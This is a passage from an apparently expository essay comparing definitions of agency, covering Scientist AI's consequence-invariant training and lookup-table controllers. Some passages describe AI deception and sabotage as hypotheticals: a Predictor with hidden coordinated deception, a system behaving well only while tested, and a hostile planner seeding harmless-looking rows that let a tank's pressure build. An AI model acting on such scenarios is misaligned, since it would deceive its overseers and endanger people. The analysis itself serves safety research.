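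Running in circles is easy to predict from habits because the same few contexts recur. The four goals all predict the circles worse than random guessing, which would score 34.66. But when the triangle heads to the magenta balloon, the destination predicts nearly every step, while the device description has to learn what the triangle does in each new context.

The wall-follower is clearly a device by this measure, although "avoid walls" wasn't among the four goals, and it is hard to say how much adding it would strengthen the case for "agent". The path with a change of destination shows how much the list matters. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to switch goals, the odds went from a trillion to one for "device" to 700 trillion to one for "agent", even though the triangle's path was the same. They call the resulting probability subjective, which seems right, since two observers with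 different lists can both calculate correctly and still disagree.

The thermostat is a borderline case because its device and agent descriptions are about equally simple and predict about equally well. The device description is "if the temperature is below the setting, start heating", and the agent description is "keep the temperature close to the setting".

A system can be purely reactive on the inside and still be an agent in the explanatory sense. Orseau and colleagues use the example of the policy network from AlphaGo, DeepMind's go program. The network only reacts to the current board, but it plays well even with AlphaGo's search turned off. A description of the network as a device is mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights, but the description "it wants to win at go" is very short and predicts a lot about its moves.

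The same reasoning applies to a table holding an optimal policy. If the table covers a complicated game, its rows take up far more space than a statement of the goal, and somebody who knows the goal and can work out good moves could predict most of them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) gives a way to score this predictability. It takes a utility function, finds the most random policy that achieves a given level of expected utility, and checks how well this policy predicts the system's choices. The score uses the level that predicts best. If each situation has a single best action, a table of best actions is almost perfectly predictable in this way, and the score doesn't depend on how the actions are stored.

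Comparing description lengths is complicated by the planning needed to turn a goal such as "win at go" into moves. In the grid experiment, the observer did this planning, and it did not count towards the length of the agent description. Orseau and colleagues also consider a general version that covers every computable device and gives a weight of 2^−ℓ to a device whose description takes ℓ bits. A planning program is itself a device, so any agent can also be described as a device that combines a planner with a goal. That description is longer than the agent description only by the length of the planner, however complicated the behaviour is. Penalising devices for slow computation creates the opposite problem, because the agent description, whose planning is not counted, might then be favoured for almost everything. Orseau and colleagues suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals, which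 gives the observer one more choice to make.

### Looking for the parts of an agent

We may be able to predict what a system does by assigning it a goal, even if nothing inside the system corresponds to that goal. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (Altair, 2024) therefore distinguishes agent behaviour from agent structure. Agent behaviour means pushing events towards a target they wouldn't otherwise have reached, and the more specific the target, the more agent-like the behaviour. Agent structure refers to how the system works internally.

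Altair's working hypothesis is that agent structure has three parts. A world model starts out uninformed and improves with observations. A planning module generates candidate actions and uses the world model to predict their outcomes. A representation of values determines which predicted outcome is best, and the system takes the action that leads to it. A valve controller built this way would predict the tank's temperature and pressure under each of the four valve settings and pick the setting whose predicted result best meets its goal. A controller that looks up the row for "temperature 9, pressure 4" in a table could choose the same setting without predicting or comparing outcomes.

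The wall-follower shows that a system can perform perfectly without the internal structure of an agent. Staying against the left wall eventually leads to the exit in any maze without loops, so the rule works in infinitely many mazes with no map, plan or representation of the exit. Altair's explanation is that the environments aren't varied enough. If the maze has loops and the goal is on an island in the middle, the wall-follower may go round the outside forever, while a system that maps the maze could notice that it has returned to the same place.

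The thermostat has at most one of the three parts, since its setting arguably represents what it should achieve. Nothing in it predicts how the heater will affect the room. The table of optimal actions has none of the parts. Altair describes such tables as having in some sense no structure at all, even when they perform as well as any agent.

The structural approach can't classify the go network without more work. Nobody programmed a search into the network, but it may still compute something like one. With many layers, it could have learned to represent likely replies and compare them before choosing a move, or it could rely entirely on patterns. Its list of moves would be the same in both cases, so someone would have to study the computation inside the network to find out. For the same reason, enumeration can't settle the structural question even for a tiny system.

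Altair would like a theorem showing that sufficiently good behaviour guarantees some minimum amount of agent structure. A research team of six worked on this with Altair in early 2024 but didn't reach a precise conjecture. Altair would be just as interested in a disproof, meaning a system that performs well very broadly with no agent structure.

### What would happen if actions had different effects

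*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) objects to definitions of agency based on compression on two grounds. First, if a system makes only a single two-way choice, the description of its behaviour is already about as short as it can be, so attributing a goal to the system can't shorten it. Second, a description of what a system does doesn't show whether the result is purposeful or accidental. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is optimal for stopping the water, but it isn't an agent.

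Their alternative is a causal definition, under which a system is an agent if it would have adopted a different policy had its actions affected the world differently. The rock is not an agent, because it would be the same if the pipe were wider. But a firm that sets prices to maximise profit would qualify, since it would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

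They illustrate this with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse can go left or right, but there is ice, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse goes right, it finds the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

and if it goes left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose somebody starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten. A mouse that has had time to learn this will go left, and so this mouse is an agent. Next to it, put a mechanical mouse whose whole policy is one stored instruction, "go right". Before the change, the two made the same choice every time. Afterwards, the mechanical one continues to go right and finds the cheese 30% of the time.

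Kenton and colleagues turn the test into a procedure for finding agents and their goals by experiment. The experimenter changes one rule of the set-up at a time, such as how slippery the ice is, and checks whether the mouse's policy changes. Further experiments cut some of the connections. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse should stop adapting to the ice, which shows that it cared about position only as a means. If its choices no longer affect its position, it should stop adapting to the cheese as well. Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies every decision and goal correctly under five assumptions. The assumptions are demanding because every agent has to choose optimally after each change, and the experimenter has to be able to make it aware of the change.

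A thermostat on its own fails the test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is too cold, making the room colder. A wall-follower also keeps following walls regardless of what this achieves. The go network fails once training ends, because its weights no longer change. The table of optimal actions is also fixed, so it fails too.

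But Kenton and colleagues add that the answer changes if we include the process that created the system. If the engineers had known that the device would cool the room, they would have designed the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. The same is true of a trained network together with its training. The ACAS Xu table is a clear example, because its designers calculated the advisories from a model of how aircraft move. If aircraft turned more slowly, the same calculation would have produced different rows. The finished table can't adapt, but a company that recalculates its table every week from fresh results has a system that adapts once a week.

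This can matter for safety. Some researchers proposed a recommender system that optimises the clicks predicted by a model of its users instead of their actual clicks, and argued that it would have no incentive to manipulate people's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. If developers fit it to past clicks, a change in how people's opinions respond to recommendations would change the predicted clicks, and so the policy that training produces. The recommender with its training process therefore adapts to how it can influence people, which is evidence that the influence is directed.

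Whether a system passes the test can depend on where one draws its boundary. Take a chess engine that plans with a stored list of the rules. If somebody secretly changes how pawns move, the engine will keep planning under the old rules, but it will adapt at once if somebody edits the list. The engine passes the test if one regards the edit as informing it of a change, but not if one regards the edit as building a slightly different engine. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision or a goal depends on which variables the modeller includes. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) extends this to claim that each of four properties commonly associated with agency depends on an arbitrary choice of reference frame. One of the four is individuality, and nearly every agent has several plausible boundaries between itself and its environment.

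*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that agency would then be a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of a system. It proposes three ordered classes of information processing, with genuine agency possible only in the highest. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also tries to locate agency in the system itself. It builds on Kenton and colleagues' definition but also requires that the system can represent how its actions relate to outcomes. This requirement brings back part of the structural approach and would exclude a bare table even if somebody kept rewriting it.

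The objection is fair, but it isn't necessarily a defect that the answer depends on where we draw the system's boundary. "Does this table adapt?" and "Does this table adapt if we count the company that updates it?" are both factual questions with definite answers. Problems arise mainly when someone presents an answer to one as an answer to the other.

### Scientist AI and the pillars of agency

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes building a powerful AI that is not an agent. This "Scientist AI" would explain observations and estimate the probability that a statement is true, but would not pursue goals in the world.

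They break agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system and its freedom to choose among them. Goal-directedness is a preference for some outcomes over others. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. A completely paralysed person may be highly intelligent and have strong wishes, but has no affordances. A classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities has no preference between outcomes, but it would have one if its developer artificially gave one class double weight.

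Bengio and colleagues hold that a system needs all three pillars to pose the dangers they describe, and that eliminating any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. Taken literally, that includes affordances, but limiting affordances does not eliminate them, since a controller with only four valve settings still moves a valve. They treat a self-driving car as an agent with a narrow range of actions, which might be safe enough to use but is still an agent. Even an AI that only answers questions can influence the world through the people who act on its answers. Because agency comes in degrees, they restrict two pillars in their own design, removing goal-directedness and greatly reducing affordances.

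Scientist AI takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs the probability that the answer is true. Bengio and colleagues reduce its affordances by giving each question exactly one correct probability, given the data and the starting assumptions, so that a perfectly trained system has no choice of output. This restriction has little to do with the number of possible outputs. If Scientist AI could output only whole percentages, it would have 101 possible outputs, and a hidden agent could still use them to steer its users. By this standard, the valve controller's freedom lies in the 768 rows that its specification left open, and a specification that fixed every row would remove that freedom, however many settings the valve had. Scientist AI's input space is large, because people can ask it about almost anything.

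A question can have more than one correct answer when the forecast affects the outcome. Suppose that publishing a 70% chance of a bank failure would frighten depositors enough to make the chance 70%, while publishing 5% would keep them calm enough to make it 5%. Either forecast would be accurate, so an accurate forecaster could still choose whether to cause a panic. The 2025 proposal deals with this by having the system predict what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Questions with contradictory premises also lack a single correct answer, because a probability conditional on something impossible is undefined, and the system should refuse them. Even when the correct probabilities are well defined, a trained network will only approximate them.

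Scientist AI is also memoryless in the sense used here. It starts afresh with each question and gives the same answer to the same query. It is designed this way because an agent needs a lasting record of its goals and situation. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could get round this by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carrying out the answers and feeding the results into the next question. The combination would be an agent, though Scientist AI itself would be unchanged.

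A follow-up, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), rests the case mainly on how developers train the Predictor, the part that makes predictions. Training must be "consequence-invariant", meaning it never rewards or selects a Predictor for the effects its predictions have once people use them. It compares predictions only with a fixed set of data. Developers mustn't even choose between two versions of the Predictor by checking which one's forecasts were more accurate after release, because that would favor a version that had made the world more predictable.

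The Predictor may still contain a model of agents and forecast what they will do, and it may predict the effects of its own answers. Consequence-invariance is supposed to prevent it from giving an answer because of those effects. This is close to the causal definition with the creation process included. If predictions had different effects on the world, consequence-invariant training on the same data would produce the same Predictor.

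Could training produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, for instance one with a goal-seeking process hidden inside? Bengio and colleagues consider harms that would take many coordinated wrong answers, and derive the bound

P(dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

They group all possible Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any group, before training favours some over others. C_bad is the largest factor by which training could multiply this fraction. If R_shell is one in a billion and C_bad is a thousand, the risk is at most one in a million.

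These numbers are only an illustration, and the bound is only as good as the values one can justify. Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell is tiny because coordinated deception is a very special pattern of errors, and that C_bad should be modest because nothing in training rewards that pattern. The argument about C_bad is more doubtful, since training might favour dangerous Predictors through a correlation nobody has thought of. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental correlations, but their argument requires them to be limited. They also don't claim to have fully solved how to find out what a network represents internally but doesn't express in words.

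The guarantee doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or the safety of agents that people build around the Predictor. The plan includes such agents, and *AI Safety* (2026) describes an arrangement in which a separate program, the scaffold, receives a goal and proposes an action, such as installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates the likely consequences, and fixed safety thresholds determine whether the action may go ahead. The arrangement as a whole pursues goals, even if the Predictor, its most capable part, does not.

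### How the verdicts compare

The table applies each approach to the four cases. Bengio and colleagues don't discuss most of the cases, so the entries for their pillars are an interpretation.

| Approach | Thermostat | Wall-follower | Go network without search | Table of optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better explained by a goal (Orseau and colleagues) | Borderline | No | Yes | Yes, if the goal is much simpler than the rows |
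| Has a model, planner and values (Altair) | No | No | Unknown without looking inside | No |
| Would adapt by itself (Kenton and colleagues) | No | No | No, once trained | No |
| Would adapt, counting its creation (Kenton and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if its designer chose the rule for the maze | Yes | Yes |
| Has all three pillars (Bengio and colleagues) | Barely | Barely | To some degree, within go | Doubtful, as it stores knowledge but doesn't reason |
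| Meets the minimum requirements (Bent) | No | No | No | No |

Every column contains some disagreement, so "non-agentic" can't be a single property that all these researchers are trying to measure. They disagree most about the table of optimal actions, which is an excellent example of goal-directed behaviour but has no agent structure and can't adapt, although the process that produced it could.

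A developer who calls a system with a bounded interface non-agentic could therefore be making several claims, and each needs its own evidence. To show that the system can't adapt by itself, the developer has to show that nothing in it changes during use. To show that it contains no planner, the developer has to examine its internal computation. To show that nobody selected it for its effects on the world, the developer needs the training records. To show that no simple goal explains its answers, the developer has to compare them with the answers a system pursuing various goals would give. A complete list of the system's answers makes this last comparison possible, but it can't replace the other three kinds of evidence.

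## Does a small table of behaviour rule out agency?

A supporter of the agency claim might reply that most of this evidence is unnecessary. If everything a system can do fits into a small table, why should anyone need its training records or a study of its internal computation? The reply rests on three premises and a conclusion:

1. A memoryless system with few possible inputs behaves exactly like some small table.
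2. A table has no agent structure. It contains no model of the world, no planner and no representation of values.
3. Replacing the system with its table changes nothing that the outside world can observe through the interface.
4. So the system is not an agent in any sense that matters.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, since anyone who runs the valve controller on all 1,024 inputs and writes down the settings has the table. If the controller chooses partly at random, the table has to store probabilities instead of settings. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as an output. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that a person will probably take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. A table that is supposed to pass for a person must therefore store the timing of each character as well as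 the text. Timing can matter for the valve controller too. If a planner inside it takes a whole number of milliseconds from one to eight to choose a setting, and another device can measure the delay, the controller has 32 possible outputs instead of four. The table is still tiny, but it needs five bits per row instead of two.

### Behaving like a table and being one

Two children can both answer every multiplication up to 12 × 12 correctly, one because she has memorised the answers and the other because she can multiply. You can't tell which is which from a table of their answers. Similarly, a table of the controller's behaviour contains no planner, but the controller may still have one.

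According to Harwood's *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), an inspector who doesn't look inside a system can't tell whether it is a table from a finite number of tests alone, because a table can imitate any function on a finite number of inputs. The tests can settle the question if the inspector also knows how long the program is, because a table needs room for every row, while a program that calculates the function stays the same length however many inputs the inspector tries.

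Suppose a table has m entries, counting inputs and outputs separately, so that it has m/2 rows. To save space, it can give each distinct entry a code word, short for common entries and long for rare ones. The code words can't all be short, because the program has to be able to tell where one ends and the next begins. If entry i occurs n_i times, the best length for its code word is log2(m/n_i) bits. Adding these up over the whole table gives a minimum length of

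L = Σ n_i × log2(m/n_i) = m × H(P)

where H(P) is the entropy of the entries, the average number of bits needed to identify one picked at random. A shorter program that gives all the right answers can't be a table of them.

Harwood's example is a program of 10^6 bits that seems to add a thousand zeros to the end of any string. If the inspector chooses inputs so that every entry is different, the entropy is log2(m), and m × log2(m) reaches 10^6 when m is about 63,000. So after correct answers to about 31,500 inputs, the inspector can rule out a table. This doesn't prove that the program calculates the intended function, since it may contain another function that agrees on those inputs.

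The bound needs adjusting when the interface is bounded, because a table that covers every possible input can list the inputs in order and identify each by its row number instead of storing it. If the valve controller's four settings are equally common, Harwood's formula counts 11 bits for each input and three for each output, or 14,336 bits in total. The ordered table takes 2,048 bits. The smaller figure is the one to use, because a 5,000-bit controller could easily hold the ordered table, even though the larger figure implies that it is too short to contain a table.

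The smaller collision-avoidance network that Jia and Rinard trained has 10,755 parameters, which take about 344,000 bits at 32 bits each. An ordered table with one of five advisories for each of the 860,672 grid points takes at most

860,672 × log2(5) ≈ 2.0 million bits

The network is almost six times smaller than the table, which suggests that it calculates its advisories instead of storing them. But this depends on how evenly the advisories occur. If 95% of the grid points had "clear of conflict" and the other four advisories shared the rest equally, the table would compress to about 333,000 bits, slightly less than the network. Neighbouring points also tend to share an advisory, which a good compression program could use to compress the table further.

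The network also disagrees with the original table at about 27,000 points. A list of corrections would take up to 227,000 bits, bringing the total to up to 571,000. The comparison favours the network more if the table must store the network's five numerical scores for each point instead of a single advisory, because at 32 bits per score that table would need up to 138 million bits.

Even if the network calculates its advisories rather than looking them up in a table, this is very weak evidence that it is an agent. The rule "open the valve fully at level 12 or above" is also much shorter than the table rows it replaces, but it does no planning. The network may only have learned where the boundaries between the five advisories lie.

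Length is even less informative about large programs. A valve controller with 270 million parameters could contain a table, a planner or both. Harwood notes that a table may be the shortest program when there are only a few inputs, but developers don't always write the shortest program, and training doesn't always find it.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, bases a definition on the same contrast. A system memorises if its description gets longer as it covers more answers, and it knows a subject if a description of fixed length covers an unlimited number of them. An electronic circuit that adds numbers needs about twice as many gates for numbers twice as long, so Choi doesn't count it as knowing addition. A fixed program that can add numbers of any length does know it, even though it gives the same answers as the circuit on every number the circuit can handle. The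 definition is awkward to apply to the valve controller, whose set of inputs never grows. We would need to know how the controller would cope with a larger valve problem, and we can't tell that from its 1,024 answers.

### When good performance requires structure

Cross observes in *Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured* that good performance in a single finite environment never requires more than a table. A finite table can come as close to optimal as one likes by listing the best action for more and more combinations of history, starting point and goal. To find when good performance does require more, Cross considers a series of larger and larger environments and asks how quickly a policy's performance grows with them, measuring performance as the probability of success summed over all starting points and goals.

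A table policy has a finite list of entries and one default action for everything else. Once the environments grow beyond what the list covers, every new task gets the default action. So in the long run, the policy's performance can't grow faster than that of a system that always takes the default action.

For example, suppose a robot on an n-by-n grid must get from any starting cell to any target cell, or stay where it is if it starts at the target. This makes n^4 tasks. A robot that always moves left passes through the target only if the target is in the same row and not to the robot's right, which is true of n^2 × (n + 1)/2 tasks. A table with the best move for every situation on a 10-by-10 grid completes all 10,000 tasks there. The table has no entries for a 100-by-100 grid, so it always uses its default move, "left", and completes 505,000 of the 100 million tasks, or about 0.5%. A short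 program that compares the robot's position with the target's completes every task on both grids.

Cross proves that a policy whose performance grows faster than that of every constant action can't be a table, so it must take each of at least two actions in response to infinitely many inputs. Cross models a policy as a machine with finitely many states, which reads the history and goal one character at a time and chooses its action according to the state it ends in. Such a machine can sort infinitely many inputs only by going round loops. The two actions belong to different states, so the machine needs at least two different loops. A very simple example takes one action if the input ends in 0 and another if it ends in 1.

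Cross interprets the two loops as a sign that the machine exploits a pattern in its inputs, but says this is still far from enough to call a policy an agent. Proving that robust policies must contain world models, search or values is a goal for future work.

None of this pressure applies to the valve controller, because a table with 1,024 rows can give the correct output for every input it will ever receive. A common reason to suspect an agent behind competent behaviour is that a table would be impossibly large, and that reason does not apply here. Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025), in *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, illustrate this reason with somebody choosing between walking to campus and taking the bus. A table for this choice would need an entry for every variation in the weather, the reliability of the bus, the timing and the person's goals. They conclude that a realistic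 agent in a complex environment has to represent how such things affect the value of each action, but a controller with ten input bits is not in a complex environment in this sense.

But a system may contain more structure than its task requires. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes an experiment in which a network learned modular addition, which wraps round like the hours on a clock. The network first memorised answers, then learned a general method, and then removed the parts that had done the memorising. On a clock with 100 hours there are only 10,000 possible sums, so a table would be enough for a problem of this kind. Developers might also put a powerful general-purpose model behind the valve's ten bits because they already had one.

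Some theorems also seem to cast doubt on the premise that a table has no agent structure. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) shows that one can reconstruct a model of the environment from the policy of a sufficiently capable agent. The method is to give the agent many different goals and look at its choices. For example, if it can reach a goal by either of two slippery routes, its choice is evidence of which route is less slippery, and further goals can narrow down the probability of slipping on each.

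The original theorem requires an agent that can achieve every goal of depth n, where depth measures how much planning a goal requires. The error of the reconstructed model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) proves a version for less general agents, with an error proportional to log n / n. Ignoring constant factors, a depth of 10,000 gives an error of 1% under the original theorem and about 0.1% under the newer one.

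The reconstruction uses only the agent's choices, so it would work just as well on a table that lists them. In one sense, then, the table has a world model. Somebody who studied its rows could learn something about the world, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) mentions that even an action policy can be viewed as implicitly containing a world model. But the table doesn't use the information in its rows to predict anything, and Altair's idea of agent structure requires a planner that does.

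The valve table also holds only 2,048 bits, so no method can extract more than that about the tank from it. And because the controller doesn't accept goals as inputs, an experimenter can't query it in the way these theorems require. It therefore seems safe to assume that small tables have no agent structure, as long as "structure" means working parts and not facts that an outsider could infer.

### The same answers from a planner

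Suppose one valve controller is a planner of the kind Altair describes, and another is a table of the planner's choices. They agree on all 1,024 inputs, but they could still behave differently in at least three circumstances.

The first is a change to the interface. Suppose the plant installs a second pump and adds an eleventh input bit for it. There are now 2,048 possible inputs, but the table has rows for only 1,024. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same point with a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 and so has no entry for 13 × 12. A planner whose model already covers both pumps could use the new bit immediately.

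The table and the planner also differ in how they respond to corrections. If engineers correct 100 rows of the table, the other 924 stay the same. If they train the planner on the same 100 corrections, its model of the tank or its goal may change, and then any of its answers might change. The engineers would have to rerun all 1,024 checks to find out.

The controllers may also receive an input that nobody listed, such as the date from a hidden clock or a drop in the supply voltage. A controller that is only a lookup table has no row for that input, but a planner could take it into account, perhaps in ways its designers never intended.

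Harwood similarly argues that structure matters because it helps predict what a system will do in situations where nobody has seen it perform. But in the discussion below the post, Harwood agrees that there is little interesting difference between two programs that give the same output for every conceivable input. Harwood considers this a marginal case because people and language models can receive far more inputs than they could store, but it is the case that applies to systems with a bounded interface. The difference between the planner and the table matters to the extent that the interface, the training or the list of inputs might change. It may matter very little for a sealed controller that stays in a plant for twenty years, and a great deal for a model that its developer updates every month.

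The argument has a more basic problem, which would remain even if nothing ever changed. The table steers the tank exactly as well as the planner does. Denying that the table is an agent assumes that agency depends on internal parts, but concluding that the original system isn't an agent either, because it behaves like the table, assumes that internal parts make no difference. These assumptions contradict each other. If internal parts matter, the system may be an agent even though its table isn't. If only behaviour matters, the table is as much an agent as the system, and the test of Orseau and colleagues, which is based only on behaviour, would give both the same score.

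### Block's conversation machine

Philosophers have had a similar argument about intelligence for decades. In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (Block, 1981) describes a machine that could pass this test without any intelligence. A huge team of programmers first lists every conversation that people could type in an hour where one side's replies are all sensible. To make the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

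When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that start with that sentence, picks one at random and types out the next line. When the judge replies, it finds the conversations that start with all three lines so far, and so on until the hour is over. Block held that this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies belongs to the programmers. He compared it to a man who seems brilliant at chess because he plays two grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other.

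One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block mentions an estimate of 10^1500 strings for an hour's conversation, and Choi calculates that even a table for 100-word conversations with a vocabulary of 10,000 words would need 10^400 entries. Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the theory he was attacking is about the concept of intelligence. The objection doesn't apply to the valve table, which fits in 256 bytes.

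Block denies that a table has the intelligence its behaviour suggests. He concludes that two systems can behave identically, and would do so whatever anyone said to them, while only one of them is intelligent. Applied to agency, this supports the premise that a table is not an agent, but undermines the inference that the system it imitates is not an agent either.

Block's view remains influential. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) reports that many courses on the philosophy of AI begin with it. The view also has critics, and *Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, reveals its lack of intelligence.

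McDermott argues, against Block, that the table might be intelligent. Suppose someone has written a correct computer model of Aunt Bertha's mind. Compilers often "unroll" loops, replacing an instruction to repeat a step three times with three copies of the step. If the conversation can last only an hour, enough such transformations will turn the whole model into an enormous tree of if-statements, which is equivalent to Block's table. Each transformation is mechanical and leaves the replies unchanged. McDermott can find no plausible point at which the program would stop being intelligent, and concludes that if the model has mental states, so does the table.

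A program can do the same to the valve planner by working out what the planner would choose for each of the 1,024 inputs and storing the answers. If McDermott's reasoning carries over to agency, the resulting table should be as much an agent as the planner.

This is not very convincing in the case of the valve. A heap of sand differs from three grains, even though there is no exact point at which removing grains stops it being a heap. The finished table has also lost something identifiable, the planner's model of the tank. Changing that model can change the planner's answers, but the table has no model to change, because the program did all the predicting and comparing while filling in the rows.

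McDermott's case for the conversation table also relies on memory, which the valve table lacks. The conversation machine chooses each reply based on everything the judge has typed so far, so some of its states correspond to memories, such as remembering that the judge asked three arithmetic questions.

### Putting the table in place of the system

Engineers can avoid inferring the system's structure from its table by actually replacing the system with the table. They run the system on all 1,024 inputs, store the answers, and swap the system for a chip that only looks up rows. The chip has no planner, whatever the original contained. It can't react to a hidden clock, and it can take the same time over every answer. Because the replacement has actually been made, rather than just imagined, it follows that the installed controller has no agent structure.

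In an ordinary test, a system that could recognise the test might behave well during it and badly afterwards. It would gain nothing by doing so under this procedure, because the engineer installs the answers it gave during the test. Any bad answers would be in the table, where an inspector could find them.

It does have costs. The table can't improve with experience, and each update means recording and checking the answers again. If the original system has memory, the engineer also has to record what happens for every pair of internal state and input, and a chip that reproduces this is no longer memoryless. (A memoryless table can also become one component of a larger program that has memory, and then the question of agency arises again for the whole.)

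But these tables are often small enough to store. A table of the advisories from one collision-avoidance network would take at most 250 kilobytes, and a table covering all 35 combinations of the two remaining inputs would take about 9 megabytes. The original table was far larger because it held numerical scores, which a table of advisories would omit.

Replacing a system with a table doesn't change where the answers came from. In 2019, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, a question listed on LessWrong's *Agent-Structure Problem* page. The discussion that followed broadened the conjecture, so that the architecture may be in the program itself, in the program's causal history or in the process that brought the program to someone's attention. A giant table that behaves like an agent seems to refute the original conjecture, but it isn't an obvious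 counterexample to the broader one, because it might take an agent's search to find a table that behaves so well.

Even for the valve, good tables are rare enough to need an explanation. The specification for high temperatures fixes the output in 256 rows, and a table filled in at random would get them all right about once in 10^154 attempts. Something has to select the right answers, such as an engineer, a training process or, in the case of a wasp that repeats a fixed routine, evolution. The ACAS Xu table was computed before any aircraft carried it, using dynamic programming, which works backwards from the possible outcomes of an encounter to calculate how good each action is.

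It makes sense to say that the planner that filled in the valve table was an agent and that the table is not an agent but something the planner produced, as a letter is something its writer produced. Block compares his machine with a two-way radio. A person at the other end of a radio hears each question before answering it, whereas the programmers of Block's machine finish their work before the judge types anything and never receive the judge's messages. The planner is in the same position. If the plant replaces the tank with a larger one, the planner can't react, and the table continues to give the answers that suited the old tank.

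A table can still carry out a plan after the planner that filled it in has been removed. The specification left 768 rows free, and a planner that wanted the tank to fail could have chosen settings for them that look harmless one at a time but let the pressure build up whenever the pump is off. Removing the planner would make this plan easier to find, because an inspector with a good model of the tank could follow the consequences of every row while the rows stayed the same.

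If an honest engineer and a hostile planner produced identical tables, the tank would behave the same way under both. A table's origin therefore matters mainly as evidence about rows that nobody can judge. When a specification covers only some rows, or experts disagree about the right answers, it is reasonable to trust a table less if it came from a system whose aims nobody understands.

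## How far a system can steer through a narrow interface

The hostile planner that filled in the valve table had only four settings to work with. Control theory does place a limit on what a system with so few outputs can do, but the limit applies to something more specific than damage.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain something is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because one yes-or-no question settles how it landed. If a tank's temperature is equally likely to be at any of 16 levels, finding the level takes four questions that each halve the possibilities, so the entropy is 4 bits. When some possibilities are likelier than others, the entropy is lower. The general formula, for possibilities with probabilities p, is

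H = −Σ p × log2(p)

and a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another. Suppose the tank has a broken gauge that shows only whether the temperature is in the upper or lower half of the scale. Reading it leaves eight of the 16 levels possible, which is 3 bits of uncertainty, so the gauge and the temperature share 4 − 3 = 1 bit. A stuck gauge shares no information with the temperature. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of either variable, so the output of a device with four possible outputs shares at most log2(4) = 2 bits with anything, however much the device observes.

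### What a controller gains by observing

*Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (Touchette and Lloyd, 2000) uses these measures to compare two kinds of controller. A closed-loop controller, such as a thermostat, responds to the state of the system it controls. An open-loop controller, such as a hand brake, acts without observing that state.

Let X be the state of the system before the controller acts, X′ the state afterwards, and C the controller's action. Their theorem is

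H(X) − H(X′) ≤ ΔH_open + I(X; C)

The left side is the uncertainty that the controller removes. On the right, ΔH_open is the most that an open-loop controller could remove, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state and the action. Each bit that the controller gathers can therefore reduce uncertainty about the result by at most one extra bit.

Their example is a single bit that the controller can either leave alone or flip, like a lamp with a push button. If the lamp starts out equally likely to be on or off, it stays that way whether or not someone in another room presses the button, so ΔH_open is zero. Someone who can see the lamp can press the button only when the lamp is on, so it always ends up off, and one bit of observation has removed one bit of uncertainty.

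If the controller misreads the lamp 10% of the time, the lamp ends up off with probability 0.9. Uncertainty about the lamp's state falls from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, a reduction of 0.53 bits. The mutual information between the lamp and the noisy reading is also 0.53 bits, so the controller again achieves the maximum reduction.

A controller doesn't always reach this limit. If the lamp starts on only 20% of the time, the same noisy reading provides 0.36 bits of information, but the controller removes only 0.25 bits of uncertainty. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) shows that when every action removes the same amount of uncertainty, a controller reaches the limit only if its action reveals nothing about the final state. Here the action does reveal something, because the lamp ends up on 31% of the time after a reading of "on" and 3% of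 the time after "off". The action and the final state share about 0.10 bits of information, which equals the shortfall.

The proof is short. Take all the occasions on which the controller chooses one particular action. On those occasions it might as well be an open-loop controller that always does the same thing, except that it acts on a narrower range of starting states. It can't remove more than ΔH_open from that range. Averaging over the actions gives

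H(X′ | C) ≥ H(X | C) − ΔH_open

where H(X | C) is the uncertainty about the state that remains for someone who knows the action. Somebody who doesn't know the action can only be more uncertain about the result, so H(X′) is at least as large as H(X′ | C). Subtracting from H(X) gives the theorem.

The argument assumes a single step, a fixed set of actions, and a state X that includes everything the controller observes that also affects the result. For the valve controller, X must cover the pump and the pressure as well as the temperature. (Physicists have since obtained an analogous result for the physical entropy of systems under repeated feedback, according to *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012).)

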